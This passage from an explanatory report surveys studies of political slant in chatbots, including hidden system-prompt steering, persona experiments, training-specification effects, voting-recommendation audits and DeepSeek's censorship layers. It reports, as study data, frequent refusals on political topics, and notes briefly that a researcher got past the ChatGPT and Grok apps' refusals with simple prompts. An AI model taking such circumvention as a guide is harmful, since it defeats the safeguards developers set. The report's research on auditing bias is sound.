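Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five open questions for each experiment, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis. Most of their system prompts were short, invented texts that began with a sentence like "You are a helpful assistant". For religion, they added one of 20 worldviews, for example by telling the model it was a Christian who believed the Bible was true. For politics, they had the model sympathize with one of 20 controversies, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's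 2016 campaign, but told it not to state this view openly. The questions never mentioned the controversy.

They also wrote a second version of the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, slanted toward a conservative Christian worldview. They told Grok to favour answers in line with "traditional values" and to check media reports against "biblical values". In every experiment, some pairs used the same prompt twice, to show how often the test raised a false alarm.

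| Slant added to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious worldview | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious worldview | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Political controversy | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Political controversy | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Political controversy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
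| Conservative Christian (xAI's prompt) | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Altogether, the test detected 444 of 454 changes and raised 5 false alarms in 196 identical pairs. Nine of the ten misses involved religion, even though the slant was more explicit in those prompts. Some of the 20 worldviews, such as agnosticism or the belief that all religions contain some truth, may be close to how a chatbot discusses religion by default.

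All 37 detections in the Grok result concern a single edit, so they show that the test reliably detects that edit, but not how many other edits to a long prompt it would detect.

In one of the paper's examples, Kröger and Barkett asked a model about abortion under a plain prompt, and it listed areas of common ground and the main points of dispute. They then told it that it was a respected member of a conservative Christian community and should never mention its faith. This time it said societies should protect "the most vulnerable and defenseless" and stressed adoption and help for families. The second answer is polite and contains no obvious falsehood, so someone who saw only that answer would have little reason to suspect a hidden instruction.

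#### False alarms and missed steering

An alarm means that the answers changed, but not necessarily that they became more conservative or that the change was related to politics. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can set off the test. The controls in *Don't Change My View* don't address this, because the prompts in each control pair were identical. A harmless edit, such as a request for shorter answers, would have been a more useful control. Some of the political prompts also asked for "refined, subtle tones", so the test may have detected the tone rather than the belief.

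An auditor who runs the test every week with a threshold of 0.05 has about a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year, since 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93. A stricter threshold would prevent most false alarms but miss more small changes.

The test also can't find a slant that was there from the start, because it only compares one date with another. Kröger and Barkett used xAI's own prompt as their neutral baseline, although it included the line about "politically incorrect" claims. An auditor who began monitoring after xAI added that line would have noticed nothing as long as it stayed. The test could miss steering on a subject that its questions don't cover, and averaging over many questions could hide a change on just one.

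Kröger and Barkett changed only the system prompt. A developer could also steer a chatbot by retraining it or changing where it searches, and Kröger and Barkett don't know how well the test would detect either method. Even if the test did detect them, the auditor could not tell from the alarm whether the developer had changed the system prompt, the training or the search sources.

### Personas in the system prompt

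Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured how far and in which direction a system prompt moves a model's answers. In May 2026 they gave seven commercial models 70 statements from a political quiz, each with five possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They ran every model with a plain baseline prompt and with twelve personas, which were economically left-wing, economically right-wing, socially libertarian or socially authoritarian, each in three strengths. Each persona was about a paragraph long and addressed the model directly ("You believe..."). They gave each model every statement ten times under each prompt, which produced 63,700 answers.

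The persona explained about 88 percent of the variance in the economic scores and 93 percent on the scale from tradition to progress. Differences between the models explained less than 3 percent of either. On a scale from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the strongest authoritarian persona moved the average score from about 56 to about 6, and all seven models, including Claude and GPT-5, crossed the midpoint. Prompt length wasn't responsible, since a persona of similar length without political content moved DeepSeek's model by 3.9 points, compared with 37.8 for the strongest political ones.

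The models also changed their answers to mostly the same statements. Under the strongest authoritarian persona, the rank correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.79, even though the models came from seven companies that presumably used different annotators. Bućan and colleagues can't say whether this similarity comes from similar training text, similar annotator preferences or a shared skill at following instructions.

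The percentages depend on how extreme the personas are, so they are easy to over-interpret. Suppose the personas push scores 30 points to either side of the centre, and the models differ by 5 points to either side. The persona's share of the variance is then 30² / (30² + 5²), or 97 percent. If the personas push scores by only 5 points, the share for the same models falls to 50 percent. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is high partly because they chose personas that span the political range. An audit by Sakhawat and colleagues instead attributed more than 90 percent of the variance to the model. Bućan and colleagues explain that this audit kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire.

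So neither percentage shows how much an ordinary company's prompt matters. The distances are better evidence, because they show how readily the models adopted even an extreme persona.

The strongest right-wing economic persona moved the models by 52 points on average and the strongest left-wing one by 38, but six of the seven models started on the economic left and so had further to move to the right. The personas brought the models slightly closer to the left-wing extreme (7.9 points away) than to the right-wing one (11.5), so the larger shift doesn't show that models adopt right-wing views more readily. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports stronger responses to right-authoritarian than to left-libertarian personas, and a starting point on the left could explain at least part of that result. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to how strongly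 a developer worded its instruction.

### Instructions to be neutral

Companies are much more likely to tell a chatbot to be neutral than to tell it to be a revolutionary. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientists Hall, Westwood and Grimmer gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the left-leaning slant readers perceived, particularly among Republicans. Users also reported being more satisfied.

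This is closer to what developers do than any persona experiment is, and the researchers did not have to define a perfectly neutral answer themselves. However, as in Anthropic's paired-prompt test, an evasive answer can look neutral. If a chatbot replaces a clear statement about the medical risks of abortion with a list of what each side believes, readers on both sides may rate the answer as fairer but learn less from it.

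The result is also evidence that a prompt can partly mask a lean in the weights.

### Where instructions have little effect

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, found that most models barely responded to political system prompts. They asked models 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom and compared the answers under left-wing and right-wing prompts. The first prompts were single sentences, such as an instruction to answer "based on a left ideology". When these had little effect, the researchers added positions on nine issues, including abortion, immigration and guns, but most models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still hardly moved. The clear exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemma 2, a small Google model. Putting sample questions with partisan answers in the user's message changed the models' answers more.

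Many of these models were small, with one to eight billion weights, and the researchers ran them in compressed form. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* found that larger models respond more to explicit ideological cues. This would explain much of the contrast with the commercial models that Bućan and colleagues tested.

But size can't explain why GPT-4.1 didn't move. Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *personascope measuring how deeply llms adopt personas* that GPT-4.1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B took on a persona from a two-sentence system prompt at least as deeply as versions trained to have it. A reader of their post was sceptical, citing work in which trained and prompted personas differed a great deal under adversarial questions. The same Llama model showed almost no movement in English when Bianchi and colleagues tested it with partisan examples. Both models can evidently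 adopt a persona, so their failure to move probably had more to do with the instructions or the questions.

The yes-or-no format may have influenced the results. When Bianchi and colleagues reversed their questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected. A model that had adopted a political view should have switched its answers to match the new questions, while one that had only become more inclined to say "yes" would not have. The researchers also suspect that the models' training data included similar questionnaires.

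Instructions also work less well when they ask for an unusual combination of views. Bućan and colleagues wrote four more personas, one for each corner of a square with economic position on one axis and position on state authority on the other. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini stayed fairly close to where they had started, and the four positions each reached enclosed only 13 to 15 percent of the square, compared with 31 to 39 percent for the other four models. Six of the seven models got closer to the corners with familiar pairings (left-wing and libertarian, right-wing and authoritarian) than to the other two.

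These personas contained nothing about tradition and progress, yet switching from one persona to another also shifted the models' answers on that subject, by 32 to 62 points. A developer who slants a prompt on one issue may therefore change a chatbot's answers on issues the prompt doesn't mention.

Stronger wording in a persona doesn't always move a model's answers further in the intended direction. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers as a "Revolutionary Economic Leftist" than as the persona one step less extreme. Training may have limited how far left their answers went. Or the models may have played the part well, since a revolutionary could reject the moderate reforms that a quiz counts as left-wing.

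Some models refuse political personas altogether. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) attributes high refusal rates to a lack of ability, arguing that a model with few internal political concepts can't carry out the instruction and falls back on the refusals it learned in safety training. This explanation may be right for some models, but it fits commercial chatbots less well. Timoneda found that the chatbots most restrained on politics adapted most readily to the user's opinion of pineapple on pizza. This suggests that their developers had restricted an ability the chatbots already had, although agreeing about pizza requires no political concepts.

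### Changing the principles used in training

Changing a system prompt takes very little effort, but measuring the effect of a guideline requires training the model at least twice, so many fewer researchers have measured guideline effects. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic trained one model on principles that members of the public had chosen and another on principles that Anthropic had published for Claude.

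Both models were trained with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training on AI feedback. For the public version, 1,002 American adults submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates and unusable statements, which left 275. They used the voting patterns to divide the participants into two opinion groups, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.

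A statement with 86 percent support in each group scores 0.74. One with 95 percent support in one group and 60 percent in the other scores only 0.57, although its average support is high. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution, which put the cut-off at about 0.72.

About half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues kept everything else the same, including the pre-training text, the human feedback on helpfulness and the random seeds. In the notation used earlier, G changed while D and A stayed fixed, so the comparison directly measures a guideline effect.

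The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's concern with accessibility. The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

For political opinion, the researchers compared the models' answers to survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. Changing the constitution had no measurable effect on which groups a model resembled more than others. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every group, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often, which makes a model's answers less like a human respondent's.

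On questions with a factual answer, the public model seemed more likely to take a position. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The new principles thus appear to have changed when the model took a position, but not its political leaning.

Finding no political shift is weak evidence that written principles can't cause one. A rule that divided the two groups would rarely have passed the cut-off, so a strongly partisan principle was unlikely to enter the public constitution. There was also no comparison model trained on a deliberately left-wing or right-wing constitution.

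Each constitution also had only one trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Because the constitutions differed on many points at once, the results can't show which principle had which effect. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle.

The experiment does not test the prediction that guidelines have a larger effect when a model reads them directly than when human annotators apply them. To test it, researchers would have to train a second pair of models with human annotators, using one of the two constitutions for each model, and compare the difference between these models with the difference between the original pair.

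#### Training on altered specifications

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced a political difference by changing only the specification. They started with a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, or because it is associated with American culture. The researchers wrote one specification for each reason.

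1. They generated a large number of documents discussing each specification.
2. They trained one copy of a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the documents about affordability and another on the documents about American values.
3. They trained both copies on exactly the same example conversations, which expressed the cheese preferences and nothing about politics.
4. They asked both models about subjects that the examples did not cover.

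The first model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, so the results are unlikely to come from one lucky run. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

This result complicates attempts to trace a chatbot's opinions. An investigator who inspected only the example answers would have found the same harmless remarks about cheese for both models. The political difference came from the developer's written explanation of those answers, and producing it would not have required different annotators.

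It is uncertain whether such an effect would survive the much longer training of a commercial chatbot. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes adding a similar stage, using documents about AI systems that behave well or badly, to a model resembling its o4-mini. The documents' effects tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not extend to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI was not studying political values and its documents did not explain a set of later examples, whereas those of Li and colleagues did. Still, OpenAI's model was closer to a commercial one than the eight-billion-weight model in the cheese experiment.

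### From invented prompts to real ones

Experimenters' prompts are usually blunter than developers' prompts. Bućan and colleagues gave models a paragraph about who they were and what they believed. Most of xAI's published prompt for Grok 4 concerned subscriptions, search and formatting, and only a few lines affected political answers. The persona results are therefore closer to an upper limit on the effect of such lines than to an estimate of it. But if xAI was right about which lines led Grok to praise Hitler, even mild wording can have a strong effect.

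Most of these experiments also rely on questionnaires, which prevent a chatbot from answering as it normally would, for example by responding that there are arguments on both sides. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) instead gave 84 open-ended sentence beginnings to the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model produced several perspectives every time, although a slight lean remained. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) tested eleven models with 30 variations of the prompt and found that the popular Political Compass test exaggerates some models' bias and that restricting the permitted answers makes the output unpredictable.

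This problem affects measurements of movement as well as position. In the study by Bućan and colleagues, when no persona was assigned, Alibaba's Qwen model chose "neutral" for 82 percent of the statements, while Google's Gemini model did so for only 6 percent. Much of Qwen's apparent movement must therefore be from "neutral" to one side. In conversation, the same instruction might only change which argument the chatbot puts first. Bućan and colleagues accept that forcing a single choice may exaggerate how easily models move.

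An experimenter could also run the same longer role-plays under two system prompts. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), for example, a model goes through a scenario in three stages and writes both its private thoughts and its reply to the other character. This would be more realistic than a quiz, but someone would have to judge the slant of long answers.

Even a perfectly realistic experiment would show only what a prompt can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave authoritarian answers when Bućan and colleagues told it to be an authoritarian, but Anthropic gives Claude no such instruction, and its published prompts ask for balance. If Claude leaned authoritarian in ordinary use, the experiment would show that a hidden instruction could be the cause, but the lean could also have come from training.

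To show that a developer's prompt caused a chatbot's opinions, an experimenter must compare the answers that the developer's model gives with and without that exact prompt. The New York Times came close to this with Grok because xAI had published its prompts. When a company keeps its prompt secret, outsiders have to guess the wording, and only the company can run the exact comparison.

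## Outside tests of released chatbots

Outsiders can question a chatbot without seeing its system prompt, but its answers reflect the combined effect of the model's weights, its instructions and any pages it retrieves. The instructions often differ between a company's consumer app and its API. If the company has released the model's weights, testers can run the model themselves with no instructions but their own.

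### Six systems and one question about abortion

Timoneda's September 2026 audit used 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, none of them in a consumer app. Timoneda reached GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 through their developers' APIs, and ran three open models locally: Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The input at each turn was the earlier messages and replies, which suggests that Timoneda added no system prompt.

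In the abortion conversations, the user revealed one of five political identities over seven messages. A strongly conservative user wrote that life starts at conception and promised to vote only for candidates who want a complete ban. A strongly liberal user wrote that the government has no business controlling what people do with their bodies. The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Timoneda ran 50 conversations per identity on each system, plus 50 in which the user revealed nothing. The other topics were Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza.

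Timoneda used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether each answer took a position and, if so, to place it on the 0–10 abortion scale, where 10 means legal in all cases. The two judges agreed on 94 percent of answers. Both were also among the systems tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either judge alone.

| System | Access | Answers refused | Average position, lowest to highest identity group |
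|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | API | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API | 92% | near the middle |
| Grok 4.3 | API | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Local | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Local | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 | Local | 100% | none |

Only GPT usually answered questions about abortion. It told liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise. When DeepSeek took a position, it favoured a near-total ban with strongly conservative users and gave everyone else liberal answers. Mistral's positions were liberal for every group. Grok's positions ranged from moderate for strongly liberal users to a near-total ban for strongly conservative ones. Claude refused 97 percent of the time unless the user was strongly conservative.

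A tester who asked the question without revealing anything about the user would have missed nearly all of this, because every system except GPT then refused at least 98 percent of the time.

Some systems mostly refused to answer, so their average positions are based on few answers, only 65 in Claude's case. To test the results, Timoneda assumed that every refusal concealed a position at whichever end of the scale would most weaken the pattern. Under that extreme assumption, only GPT's tendency to move toward the user on abortion remains. The refusal rates don't have this weakness, because they count all the answers on which the judges agreed.

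A system that refused the question could still have taken a side earlier, in its replies to the user's opening statements. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones. Grok argued with strongly liberal users, and its replies to them averaged 3.5.

All six systems condemned Nazism, even to a user who thought history had judged the Nazis too harshly. On climate change, five systems kept to the scientific consensus when they answered, although Gemma refused to answer sceptics about half the time. On a scale where 10 is the consensus, Grok's average fell from 9.6 with a user who revealed nothing to 6.8 with a strongly sceptical one. Grok was also the only system whose answers on gun control followed the user's views on abortion. For some systems, the topic mattered as much as the user's identity. Claude refused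 to answer questions on Catalan independence 96 percent of the time, regardless of who was asking.

#### Whose policy the refusals reflect

Timoneda concludes that political restraint is a policy and that the developer decides where it applies. Every system moved toward the user's opinion in the conversations about pizza, which shows that the systems can adapt, but not that the developer chose the restraint. Annotators may have marked down opinions on abortion and tolerated opinions on pizza without being told to.

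Gemma, run locally with no Google software around it, refused in all 900 of its answers about abortion, so the refusals must come from the weights. That rules out a system prompt or an output filter as the cause, but Google's guidelines or annotators could still have influenced the weights during training.

Tests of consumer apps leave more possible explanations for a result. Timoneda cites work by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 percent in English. The cause could be the model's weights, an instruction or a filter that was stricter in Russian, and testers cannot remove any of these from an app.

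### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

In February 2026 Timoneda put the same abortion script to Grok 3. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers until the user pressed a second time. It then took a position with 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones. It agreed with users on both sides, and its answers averaged 9.2 for strongly liberal users and 1.9 for moderately conservative ones.

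By July, Grok 4.3 took positions sooner and answered conservative users more often. After being pressed a second time, it gave a position to 62 percent of moderately conservative users. It still moved toward conservatives, but its positions for liberal users averaged between 3.9 and 4.7, so it no longer agreed with them.

An ordinary bias score would barely have registered the change. With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72.

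Timoneda notes that the comparison shows that Grok's behaviour changed, but not why. The direction of the change fits what Musk has said he wants, so a deliberate change is plausible. But xAI also replaced the whole model between the two tests, so new training text, new annotators or something else could have changed the answers. The evidence for the change is also a little weaker than for the main audit, because Timoneda had not registered the February run in advance and used only GPT-5.5 to judge the two versions.

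### Voting recommendations in 479 American races

Two weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a research team called Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governor. The team used the models' APIs with web search turned on and asked about each race three times. It gave only the name of the race, demanded one candidate and told the models not to hedge or merely list both sides. 林 (2026) examined the published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*.

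| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

When choosing between the two main parties, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent. These figures exclude refusals, and as shares of all answers they fall to 75 and 66 percent. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), the two models agreed in fewer than 10 percent of the races.

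Such lopsided figures measure how consistent a preference is, not how strong. A model that rated every Democrat 51 out of 100 and every Republican 49 would pick Democrats every time if it always named the higher-rated candidate. Results can also depend heavily on the type of question. Timoneda cites a study by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

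#### What happened without search

Convovo also turned off web search for 30 races. Begeek reports that GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, chose a Republican once and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races.

Of GPT's picks from the two major parties, 96 percent were Democrats without search and 97 percent with it. Removing search barely changed this lean, so it probably came from the model's weights rather than the pages GPT read. Grok recommended no one in most races without search, and it picked Republicans only with search. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell University professor who worked on the study, says GPT's decision is mostly in the weights, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

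The case for GPT is stronger than the case for Grok. Refusing 27 times out of 30 doesn't establish which party a model favors, and three Democratic picks could easily be chance. Grok may have had too little information about the candidates. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* that a model's training ends well before polling day, so current information about a race has to come from the pages it finds.

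The weights may still have influenced the chatbots' picks even if retrieval played a role, because the model chooses the search terms and selects which pages to rely on. Begeek reports that Grok tended to search for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, energy and crime, while GPT more often looked up health care and abortion. Grok cited a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent. Convovo could test whether the pages or the model produced the Republican picks by giving Grok the pages that GPT had read. Its sources would be mainly responsible if Grok then chose Democrats, but if it still chose Republicans, the cause would have to be its weights or its instructions.

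Grok's choice of sources also seems to vary with the question. Miyazaki and Thompson traced the sources five models used when asked about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok relied heavily on the New York Times. Grok may have turned to voter guides in Convovo's test because Convovo insisted on a single name, which voter guides are written to provide.

GPT's sources also depended partly on its developer. It used Wikipedia, Axios, Reddit and the Associated Press, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) notes that it relied on outlets with OpenAI content partnerships. A company can therefore change which sources its chatbot uses on politics by signing a commercial contract, without writing any instructions about politics.

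#### The version that named the candidates

Convovo ran a larger test without search on all 479 races, this time listing the candidates and their parties. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 races (92 percent), while GPT did so in 43 races.

Convovo's much larger test doesn't clearly confirm the 30-race result, because it removed search and added names and party labels at the same time. Models may refuse more often when asked to choose between two named politicians, so the wording may have caused some of Grok's refusals. The added information could also have made GPT's task easier, since it no longer had to recall who was running. Convovo would need to test all four combinations (search on or off, names given or not) to separate the effects. Begeek doesn't report which wording the 30-race test used.

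#### Unseen text in Grok's requests

The Convovo team wrote no system prompt, but each request to Grok contained about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) that the team had not sent, or roughly 900 words of English. The team could not read or remove this text.

The 900 words may be harmless, since a developer has to describe search tools to a model and such descriptions can be long. But they could also include instructions about politics or about which sources to trust, so an API request to Grok doesn't show what the weights do by themselves. If earlier versions came with similar text, the difference between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 could be partly due to the instructions.

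#### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI told TechCrunch that API tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT, which it says is objective by default in political conversations. This objection is correct but limited. When Convovo put the same question to the ChatGPT and Grok apps, both declined to answer. The 97 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the share of ChatGPT users who are told to vote for a Democrat.

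However, Begeek reports that Parikh got past the apps' refusals with simple prompts and received recommendations much like those from the APIs. Other companies also build products on the API, and their customers may never encounter ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI's Model Spec lets users override the objectivity default by asking explicitly, so naming a candidate on request may not break its rules. But Convovo asked GPT to make a choice without telling it which party to favour, so the choice of party was GPT's.

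### Search and voting advice in Japan

xAI lets API customers decide whether Grok searches only the web or X as well, so outsiders can compare the two. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, did this during Japan's lower-house election of February 2026. They wrote profiles of invented voters who differed in sex, region and whether they lived in a city. Most profiles also included an opinion on one of 12 issues, such as nuclear power. Five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI then recommended one of eleven parties, in 36,300 queries altogether. Two of the five were the same model, Grok 4.1 Fast, with and without access to X.

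Posts from X pushed Grok slightly to the left, although Musk's politics and X's reputation in the United States might suggest the opposite. The ruling conservative Liberal Democratic Party's share of recommendations fell by 1.4 percentage points, while Reiwa Shinsengumi, on the radical left, gained 1.9 and the Social Democrats gained 0.6. The Communist Party lost 1.0, so the three left-wing parties together gained only 1.5 points. Miyazaki and Hall suggest that X's users have a broader range of political views in Japan, where it is the most popular social network.

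The prompts also differed in wording, telling one version to search the web and the other to search "the web and X". The wording probably matters less than the new pages, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

xAI's decision to connect Grok to X influences the chatbot's political answers, and here it shifted them to the left, the opposite of what its owner's politics would suggest. Someone who saw only that shift could not have inferred what xAI wanted.

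#### Why left-wing voters were sent to the Communists

A much larger effect appeared in all five models when an invented voter opposed amending the constitution. The chance that a model recommended the Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points. Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats held equally left-wing positions on the issue, but the models rarely recommended them.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to what the models could read. AI search tools can read the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, *Akahata*, but Japan's major news organizations block them. APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the blocking to copyright concerns. When the researchers asked models to sort web addresses into news media and public relations, some models often labelled *Akahata* as news. If this explanation is right, newspapers trying to protect their articles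 helped steer voters toward the Communist Party, although neither they nor the AI companies intended this.

The explanation fits the Grok results less well. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than any other type of source, yet they showed the largest shifts toward the Communist Party. The models may also have learned during training to connect left-wing opinions with the party. Miyazaki and Hall leave the question of how much training and search each contribute to future work.

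### Grokipedia

xAI also uses its model to write Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that it launched in October 2025 and presents as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians, 1,162 in February 2026 and 1,614 in November. A text classifier estimated how likely it was that the author of each sentence supported conservatives or liberals.

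In the February sample, 89 percent of the Republicans' biographies seemed to have a more conservative author on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. For Democrats the figure was 53 percent, with no shift on average. Among 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, those with more conservative voting records had biographies that seemed more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. The most liberal politicians' biographies moved left and the most conservative ones' moved right, which suggests something other than simple favouritism toward Republicans. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no clear extra shift.

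Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Their classifier doesn't distinguish endorsing a position from describing it, so some of the difference may come from longer accounts of what politicians believe. Politicians at the midpoint of the voting scale also shifted somewhat to the right, which stretching alone doesn't explain.

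The slant can spread beyond xAI's own products because other companies' chatbots can retrieve pages from its Grokipedia. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026.

### DeepSeek's service and DeepSeek's weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek runs its models on its own servers and also releases the weights, so other people can run the same models without DeepSeek's software. Its censorship of subjects sensitive to the Chinese government is therefore the best available case for separating what a developer adds around a model from what it has trained into the model.

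*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's own API in February and March 2025. The researchers collected 646 politically sensitive topics and asked DeepSeek-R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each as a social issue in China. For some topics the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A language model that refuses still writes a refusal, so software on DeepSeek's servers must have stopped these exchanges. People who run the R1 weights on their own machines bypass that software.

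A DeepSeek model may still censor its answers when it runs on another company's servers. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researchers gave it 10,030 prompts selected because R1 had censored its answers to them. V3 censored its answers to 1,344 of them, or 13.4 percent. Only 48 of these answers were direct refusals, most of them about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Since DeepSeek's servers played no part, the most likely source of the censorship is the model's weights. Microsoft could have added a filter, but it has no obvious reason to block questions about Tiananmen.

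V3 censored far less than R1 on these prompts. Some of that gap exists because the researchers chose prompts that R1 was known to fail. The rest may come from the additional training that turned V3 into R1.

DeepSeek's censorship therefore has at least two layers, a block on its servers and a tendency in the weights. The two results can't show how large each layer is, because they involve different models and different prompts. A tester could measure this by sending the same prompts to DeepSeek's app and to a local copy of the same model version, with search turned off in both. Suppose the app censored 40 answers out of 100 and the local copy censored 15. The weights would account for 15, and DeepSeek's filters and instructions would add the other 25. A tester who used only the app might conclude that removing the filter would fix all 40.

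Timoneda's 2026 audit tested a newer model running locally, DeepSeek V4 Flash, though not on the subjects that Beijing restricts most. The model refused about three-quarters of the abortion questions without the company's filters, so its weights also contain restraint on more ordinary political topics. It answered most users on Catalan independence and moved toward their views, including the views of users who supported independence. Chinese rules forbid AI-generated content that endangers national unity, but whatever training DeepSeek did to comply with them evidently did not stop the model from favoring the breakup of Spain with those users.

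## What developers disclose and what governments require

Outsiders would have to infer less from a chatbot's answers if they could read its instructions. Six large developers each publish a different part of those instructions, but as of late 2026, none publishes enough for an outsider to trace a political opinion to its source.

### What each company publishes

| Company | System prompts | Written rules for the model | Annotator guidelines |
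|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None known for ChatGPT, apart from leaks | Model Spec, in dated editions | Political portion, from 2022 |
| Anthropic | Claude.ai prompts, with dates | Constitution | None known |
| Google | None known for Gemini | Short policy guidelines for the Gemini app | None known |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Grok prompts on GitHub, with gaps | None known | Leaks only |
| Meta | None known for the Meta AI app | None known, apart from leaks | Extracts for Llama 2, from 2023 |
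| DeepSeek | One short prompt for R1, from 2025 | None known | None known |

An outsider with a chatbot's published system prompt and API access to the same model can judge the instruction effect by asking about abortion, for example, with and without the prompt. Anthropic and xAI publish their prompts, but the published texts have gaps. In May 2025 Willison compared Anthropic's published prompt for Claude 4 with a leaked copy and found that the published one lacked the instructions for tools such as web search. xAI's repository lacked the lines that the company later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts, and requests to Grok's API still carry text that customers can't read. OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's prompt, so outsiders have to rely on leaked copies.

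Even a complete system prompt can mislead readers, because a developer may also restrict political content outside it. In 2025 DeepSeek published the system prompt that its app used for R1, which gave only the assistant's name, its maker and the date. But filters on DeepSeek's servers also block some topics outright.

A specification is relevant to the guideline effect, but it only shows what the developer wanted. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left and that it wanted Llama to be able to present both sides of a contentious issue. That goal is too general for readers to judge whether a particular answer about abortion follows Meta's rules.

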